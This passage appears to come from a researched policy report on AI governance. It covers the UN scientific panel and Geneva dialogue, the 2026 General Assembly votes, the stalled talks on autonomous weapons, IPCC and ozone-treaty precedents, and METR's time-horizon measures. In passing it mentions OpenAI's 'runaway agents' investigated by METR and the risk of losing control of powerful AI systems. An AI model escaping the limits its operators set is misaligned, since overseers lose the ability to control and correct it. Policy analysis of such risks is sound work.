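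The environmental findings are much less detailed. The panel lists growing demand for energy, water and minerals, along with emissions and electronic waste, and warns that rebound effects may cancel efficiency gains. It does not estimate AI's emissions, but explains that estimates are poor partly because there is no standard way to measure and report AI's environmental effects from mining to disposal.

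Economic forecasts for AI differ so widely that they could support almost any policy. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. With full automation, one scenario has output rising about tenfold, wages falling sharply and workers' share of income dropping from around 60% towards zero. The panel draws no firm conclusion about jobs. It contrasts the shortfall among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, and infers that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because AI may not have caused the whole American shortfall.

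### The evidence problem

Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late." The panel calls this the evidence dilemma. In research on young workers, for example, economists needed several years of payroll records to detect the shortfall, and by then some graduates had probably missed a first job in their chosen field. But if governments had paid for a remedy in 2023, they would not have known whether anyone needed it.

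The dilemma is worse when technology changes quickly. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become roughly three to six times longer in the ten months between the preliminary report and the second dialogue. An annual report would then describe some systems that companies had already replaced.

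How much evidence a government should wait for before acting depends on whether it could undo a mistake. It can lift a needless restriction on a tool for sorting benefit claims, but losing control of a powerful AI system might be irreversible. That risk justifies taking precautions on weaker evidence, but it doesn't justify every precaution regardless of its drawbacks.

Some of the delay is avoidable. AI developers already have test results and records of how people use their models, but the panel notes that government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. Regulators of medicines and aircraft do not rely on voluntary disclosure. Mandatory disclosure would let governments see some of the evidence sooner, without new research.

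When the panel launched the report, Guterres urged governments to act, which the panel itself could not do. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said (UN News, 2026).

### What the Geneva dialogue produced

Governments met in Geneva five days after the report came out, which left delegates little time to absorb it. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The two-day meeting produced a co-chairs' summary that does not commit any government to anything. It records support for narrowing gaps in access to AI, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally.

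The best result of the Geneva dialogue was its attendance. The preliminary report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Many of these countries will use AI systems that they can neither build nor inspect, and in Geneva they could say what they wanted from the countries that make those systems. It is uncertain whether they can keep coming. In November, Zambia complained that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue.

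### The vote of November 2026

Zambia was explaining its abstention on a Russian draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft. The Russian news site 72news reported that the draft's title expressed support for the panel and the dialogue. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported that the text opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, called for wider access for developing countries and excluded military uses.

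The committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with Brazil, China and India in favour. Sputnik and other Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that the text duplicated existing work. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay important decisions.

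The vote does not show that 57 countries had turned against the panel. European governments had voted to appoint its members nine months earlier, and the EU objected to this text and its timing. Some countries probably also distrusted Russia, the sponsor, because it had opposed the UN resolutions on military AI the year before. Even Mexico, which voted in favour, asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. The vote may still harm the panel, because it was founded by consensus and is now associated with a contested resolution. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, according to the newspaper Kommersant, and no vote had been reported early that month.

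### What the climate panel does differently

The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies founded in 1988. Its scientists also summarise existing research and do not prescribe policy. But governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists remain responsible for the evidence and can reject wording that contradicts it.

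This procedure makes it hard for governments to disown the findings. An oil-exporting state that has accepted a sentence about the cause of global warming cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate conference. Courts can also use the findings. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered its government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court drew on an IPCC report about the cuts that rich countries needed to make, although the IPCC itself had no power over the Netherlands.

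Approval is also slow. The Council on Foreign Relations says an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Even if the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled only every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold during a six-year cycle. A report on that schedule would be too out of date to help regulate agents, though it might still be useful for slower-changing questions, such as data-centre emissions.

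The AI panel does not need government approval for its report, so it could publish within four months and state plainly that reliable control methods are lacking. But because governments have not agreed to the findings, they cannot be held to them. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the United Nations' views. A compromise would be to keep publication independent but ask every government to answer the main findings in writing before the next dialogue. The United States could still refuse, but it would have to do so publicly and say which findings it disputed.

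### Whether shared science can restrain anyone

Supporters of the panel argue that governments cannot agree on rules until they agree on the facts. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess the most advanced models, so without the panel they would rely on assessments from the companies that sell the models or the governments that host those companies. The IPCC offers some support for this view. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later.

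However, governments have sometimes cooperated without first agreeing on the facts. China and the United States affirmed human control over nuclear launches in 2024 without any panel, because neither wanted a machine to start a war. Agreeing on the facts does not guarantee action either. Nearly every government has accepted the IPCC's main findings, yet carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel have risen by more than half since its first report.

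Sceptics doubt that a body without powers can influence the most important states and companies. The United States has most of the known computing power for AI and voted against appointing the panel's members. According to the Russian site CNews, the US representative firmly rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council in September 2026, while China called for limits and close cooperation. The panel's warning about agents did not stop OpenAI's test in July 2026.

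The sceptics are right that the panel does not impose restraint, but governments did not design it to. Its findings can matter if a legislature, regulator or court with the power to act uses them, as the Dutch judges used the IPCC's. They are likely to be most useful where officials want to act but lack a measure of the danger, and least useful where a government understands the danger and prefers to accept it.

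European regulators still lack a test for Article 14's duty of oversight. The panel has proposed a brief on which governance instruments work. If it publishes the brief by the second dialogue in May 2027, regulators will have at least six months to use the evidence before the duty begins to apply.

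## How long rules take to build

European lawmakers wrote the AI Act's human oversight requirement in 2024, but by the time regulators apply it, they will be judging systems that did not exist when it was written. This is the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it.

Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, but parliaments would have to decide while they knew less. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could have kept cars out of the centre with one vote, but it had no reason to. By 1970 it had many reasons, but people could hardly leave the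 suburbs without a car.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switched it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone that a pilot steers by video is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons, such as ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, are old and don't use AI.

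Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They held three rounds of informal meetings and then set up an expert group. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

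The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years, and the one in December 2021 could have opened negotiations on binding rules. Russia, India and the United States were among the states that refused, according to the Argentine report *La ONU no encuentra el modo de regular el uso de robots* (Radio Continental). Earlier that year, UN investigators had reported that autonomous drones might already have attacked people in Libya. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the conference's outcome a missed opportunity (ICRC, 2021).

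In October 2023, António Guterres and the Red Cross's president asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, as Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023) reported. A month later, the expert group received the weaker task of drafting "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

The group then met formally for 30 days over three years, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. That is six working weeks, so some of the delay came from too little meeting time as well as from disagreement. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the treaty members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes.

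On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed on a text (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Agreement required a major concession. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine.

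### Who wanted binding rules and who did not

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations at the next review conference, in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal under such a treaty.

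The United States, Russia and Israel were the most prominent opponents. Opponents argue that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The United States has also argued that autonomous weapons can be more precise, which would spare civilians if it proved true in combat. A less public reason is that a government that expects its rival to cheat won't want to give up a weapon it could need against that rival.

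The State Department gave a further reason when it told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty talks were "likely to fail" while states disagreed so fundamentally about what the weapons were, and that states should first clarify how existing law applied. This objection was reasonable in 2023. But states had an agreed text by September 2026, and in October Washington's next proposal was still only a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, so disagreement over definitions was evidently not its only objection.

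Other countries' positions are less clear. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which leaves China to decide when that is. Reports conflict on France and Germany. International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

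### The October vote and the November conference

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and the abstainers included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*).

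In 2023 the same committee voted 164 to 5 for a text on autonomous weapons that mainly requested a report, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 2024 it voted 161 to 3 for a text that led to two days of consultations. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that an Austrian official was disappointed to get so few. The 2026 text asked for much more, but the majority for it was no larger, at about the same size as before. The United States voted against it, after opposing neither of the earlier texts. The 2026 vote also overstated support for a treaty, since a state could back negotiations while hoping for a voluntary code.

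The Assembly decides by majority, but its disarmament resolutions aren't binding. Members of the weapons convention can make binding law, but any of the 128 can block a decision. On the first morning of the November conference in Geneva, Russia prevented the adoption of an agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate.

The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The expert group will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). More than 95 countries had supported a treaty at the conference.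 The result looks like a compromise with the few that didn't, and under the consensus rule Russia keeps its veto for the next two years.

The consensus rule gives powerful states a reason to keep taking part, because nobody can outvote them, and a treaty that the main producers have accepted is more useful than one they ignore. But Antena 3 notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years (a 2003 protocol deals with clearing up unexploded munitions). If the rule keeps states in the talks but blocks new limits on weapons, it helps only the states that don't want any.

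Armies began using AI in weapons before diplomats had agreed on rules for it. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Campaigners say that drones able to choose their own targets have been used in a few places, but experts cited by the German news agency DPA see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Public information rarely shows how large a part a person played in a given strike.

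This is close to what Collingridge described. In 2014 a ban would have taken little away from armies, but its supporters were mostly warning about weapons that didn't exist. By 2026 they could point to evidence from battlefields, but a ban could take a working weapon away from soldiers who relied on it.

### How long other treaties took

The table shows the time from the first serious proposal for each agreement to the day it entered into force. The starting point is partly a matter of judgement.

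| Agreement | First proposal | Text agreed | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1953, Eisenhower's speech to the UN | 1956 | 1957 | 4 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, Irish proposal | 1968 | 1970 | 12 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 1981, UN environment agency starts work on a treaty | 1987 | 1989 | 8 |
| UN climate convention | 1988, Toronto conference | 1992 | 1994 | 6 |
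| Kyoto Protocol | 1995, Berlin mandate | 1997 | 2005 | 10 |
| Paris Agreement | 2011, Durban mandate | 2015 | 2016 | 5 |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | 2013, campaigners call for a treaty | None | None | 13 so far |

Governments took 11 years to create the IAEA, counting from the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They took 28 years to bring the Paris Agreement into force, counting all climate diplomacy from 1988.

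A treaty that is agreed quickly may also demand little. The IAEA started fast partly because it offered countries help with nuclear power, and its inspectors long concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, and stronger inspection rules followed in 1997. The climate convention set no binding limits on any country's emissions. The Montreal Protocol is the only agreement in the table that was both fairly quick and strict enough to nearly eliminate the chemicals it regulated.

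### Why ozone went faster, and how AI compares

A few chemical companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main gases that damaged the ozone layer. The American company DuPont made about a quarter. Governments therefore had few firms to supervise and persuade. DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, so a worldwide limit could create a market for its new products.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made joining more attractive than staying out. It also let members tighten the cuts by a two-thirds majority if they could not all agree, without each country having to ratify the change. The 1987 text would only have halved CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Negotiators were able to sign the first version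 before scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica because they could correct the treaty later.

AI partly meets the first condition. A few companies develop the leading models, and even fewer make the chips. But anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it openly, and armed groups can assemble simple autonomous drones from cheap components.

Some uses of AI have substitutes, but the technology as a whole does not. A data centre can run on wind power and batteries, and an officer can assess a radar warning without AI advice. But if the enemy has jammed an army's radio links, the army has no equally good substitute for a drone that can finish an attack on its own.

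Trade measures are available, but governments have mostly used them for national advantage. The European Union can keep AI systems that break its rules off its market. The United States restricts chip exports mainly to stay ahead of China, and has not offered to lift the restrictions if China accepts a common set of safety rules. No AI treaty allows members to tighten its rules by majority vote, and the Geneva talks are moving in the opposite direction.

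### How fast AI has changed

METR, the group that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, tracks AI progress by estimating each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

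16 hours ÷ 3.5 minutes ≈ 274, or slightly more than eight doublings (2⁸ = 256)

Eight doublings in three years is about one every four and a half months. If that pace continued for the two years of the new Geneva mandate, time horizons would grow more than fortyfold before the experts recommended what kind of instrument to write.

METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the latest figure is a lower bound. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which cut the estimates for some recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. A bigger limitation is that most of the tasks involve software and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of what people do at work. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and few employers would tolerate that failure rate in a person.

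The time horizon measures capability, but danger also depends on many other things. A model that can program for 16 hours does not shorten a missile's flight. Its emissions depend on the power station that supplies it, and its effect on wages depends on whether firms use it to replace staff. Systems with little capability can also do serious harm. A drone that can only recognise a human shape would have a time horizon close to zero but could kill its target, and Robodebt ruined people with a simple formula.

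Rapid progress is therefore most likely to outdate rules that refer to particular abilities. A law that specifies what models can do, or how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous one, may need revision within a year. A rule that a person must approve any attack on people would not need revision however capable the software became, although regulators would have to keep learning how companies evade it.

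### Ways to go faster

Governments can first agree on a framework treaty that sets general aims and procedures, then add protocols with specific duties as evidence arrives. This worked for ozone, where the Montreal Protocol followed a framework convention after only two and a half years. It worked more slowly for climate. The weapons convention has the same format, so the format alone does not ensure quick progress. The voting rule for adding a protocol is at least as important, and negotiators would have to settle it at the start, before anyone knows which side it will favour.

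**Agreements among fewer states.** Governments that could not ban landmines through the weapons convention negotiated outside it, and had a treaty ready to sign in 1997, about 14 months after Canada invited them to try. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions was also negotiated outside the convention. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says 15 months is enough time for such a treaty, RBC-Ukraine reports. Within the convention, the UN would have to convene a negotiating conference if at least 65 members agreed in writing, according to Stop Killer Robots, although the final text might still require consensus.

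With more than 95 supporters in Geneva, such a treaty looks feasible. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, as they did with the landmine ban. That ban still influenced outsiders. The United States, for example, made no new anti-personnel mines for decades, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But five European members near Russia announced in 2025 that they were leaving.

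The opposite approach is for the few states with the most dangerous systems to make a deal among themselves, as Washington and Moscow did when they agreed to set up a hotline in 1963. This would help more with nuclear command, since only nine governments have nuclear weapons, than with cheap drones, which dozens of countries and armed groups can build.

**Existing regulators.** The fastest rules in these cases came from officials who already had the power to act. Texas stopped new data-centre connections on the day its governor ordered an audit, and California put a labour commissioner who already had staff in charge of its law on automated dismissals. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires most countries to check whether new weapons are lawful, so they could apply stricter tests to autonomous weapons immediately.

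But each regulator covers only part of the problem. A nuclear safety agency can refuse untested software in a power station but has no authority over missiles. Governments conduct their own weapons reviews, usually in secret, and nuclear command has no outside regulator to strengthen.

**Control of chips.** Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, produces most of them. Controls on these companies can take effect quickly. The United States announced sweeping limits on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022, and they took effect within two weeks. Similar controls could slow the training of the largest models, and perhaps the growth of their electricity use. They would do little about drones, which run on small, ordinary chips, or about models already trained. Smugglers have also evaded the American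 rules, and the US government has tightened and loosened them several times while bargaining with China.

**Slowing development.** In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on technological risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. At the pace METR measured, six months is less than one and a half doublings, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was about a tenth of one. A longer slowdown would need agreement among the leading American and Chinese developers and a way to check that they kept to it.

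Extra time also helps only if governments use it. The diplomats in Geneva had 12 years, and autonomous weapons were hardly in use for most of that period, but they still lacked Russian and American consent at the end. If the technology had developed more slowly, the disagreement might only have lasted longer.

### The case against haste

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers were still debating the draft when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they added a chapter on such models. Had they moved as quickly as critics of slow lawmaking would like, they would have passed a law without rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Similarly, a law with thresholds based on training computation may cover the wrong models if developers find ways to get more from less computing, or improve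 models by letting them reason longer after training.

Established companies may also shape a hurried rule to suit themselves, because they have lawyers and technical experts ready when a legislature does not. A licence that takes a year and costs millions could put a start-up out of business but would only inconvenience Google. Illinois reduced this danger by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the main duties it imposed. However, a company's self-interest isn't always a reason to reject a rule. Limits on CFCs were right even though DuPont stood to profit from them.

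Such rules also give officials the power to refuse a company chips or order it to stop a training run, and they can use that power against a critic or a political opponent. A federal court in California found that the Pentagon had used a supply-chain law to punish Anthropic for its speech. A state that regulated everyone else might still not restrain its own army, since both the EU's AI Act and the Illinois law leave room for military or government use.

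These objections are strongest against detailed, permanent rules. Since societies can't foresee a technology's effects, Collingridge wanted them to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and to watch for early signs of error, rather than wait. A legislature could follow this advice by giving an emergency rule an expiry date, so that officials must justify renewing it, or by letting a regulator adjust a threshold while the duty stays in the law.

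States could build a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way. They could start by requiring a person to approve attacks on human targets, exempt missile defences, and let two-thirds of the members change the list of exemptions every two years. If the requirement turned out to be mistaken, they could lift it much more easily than they could recall drones that armies and armed groups had bought before it took effect.
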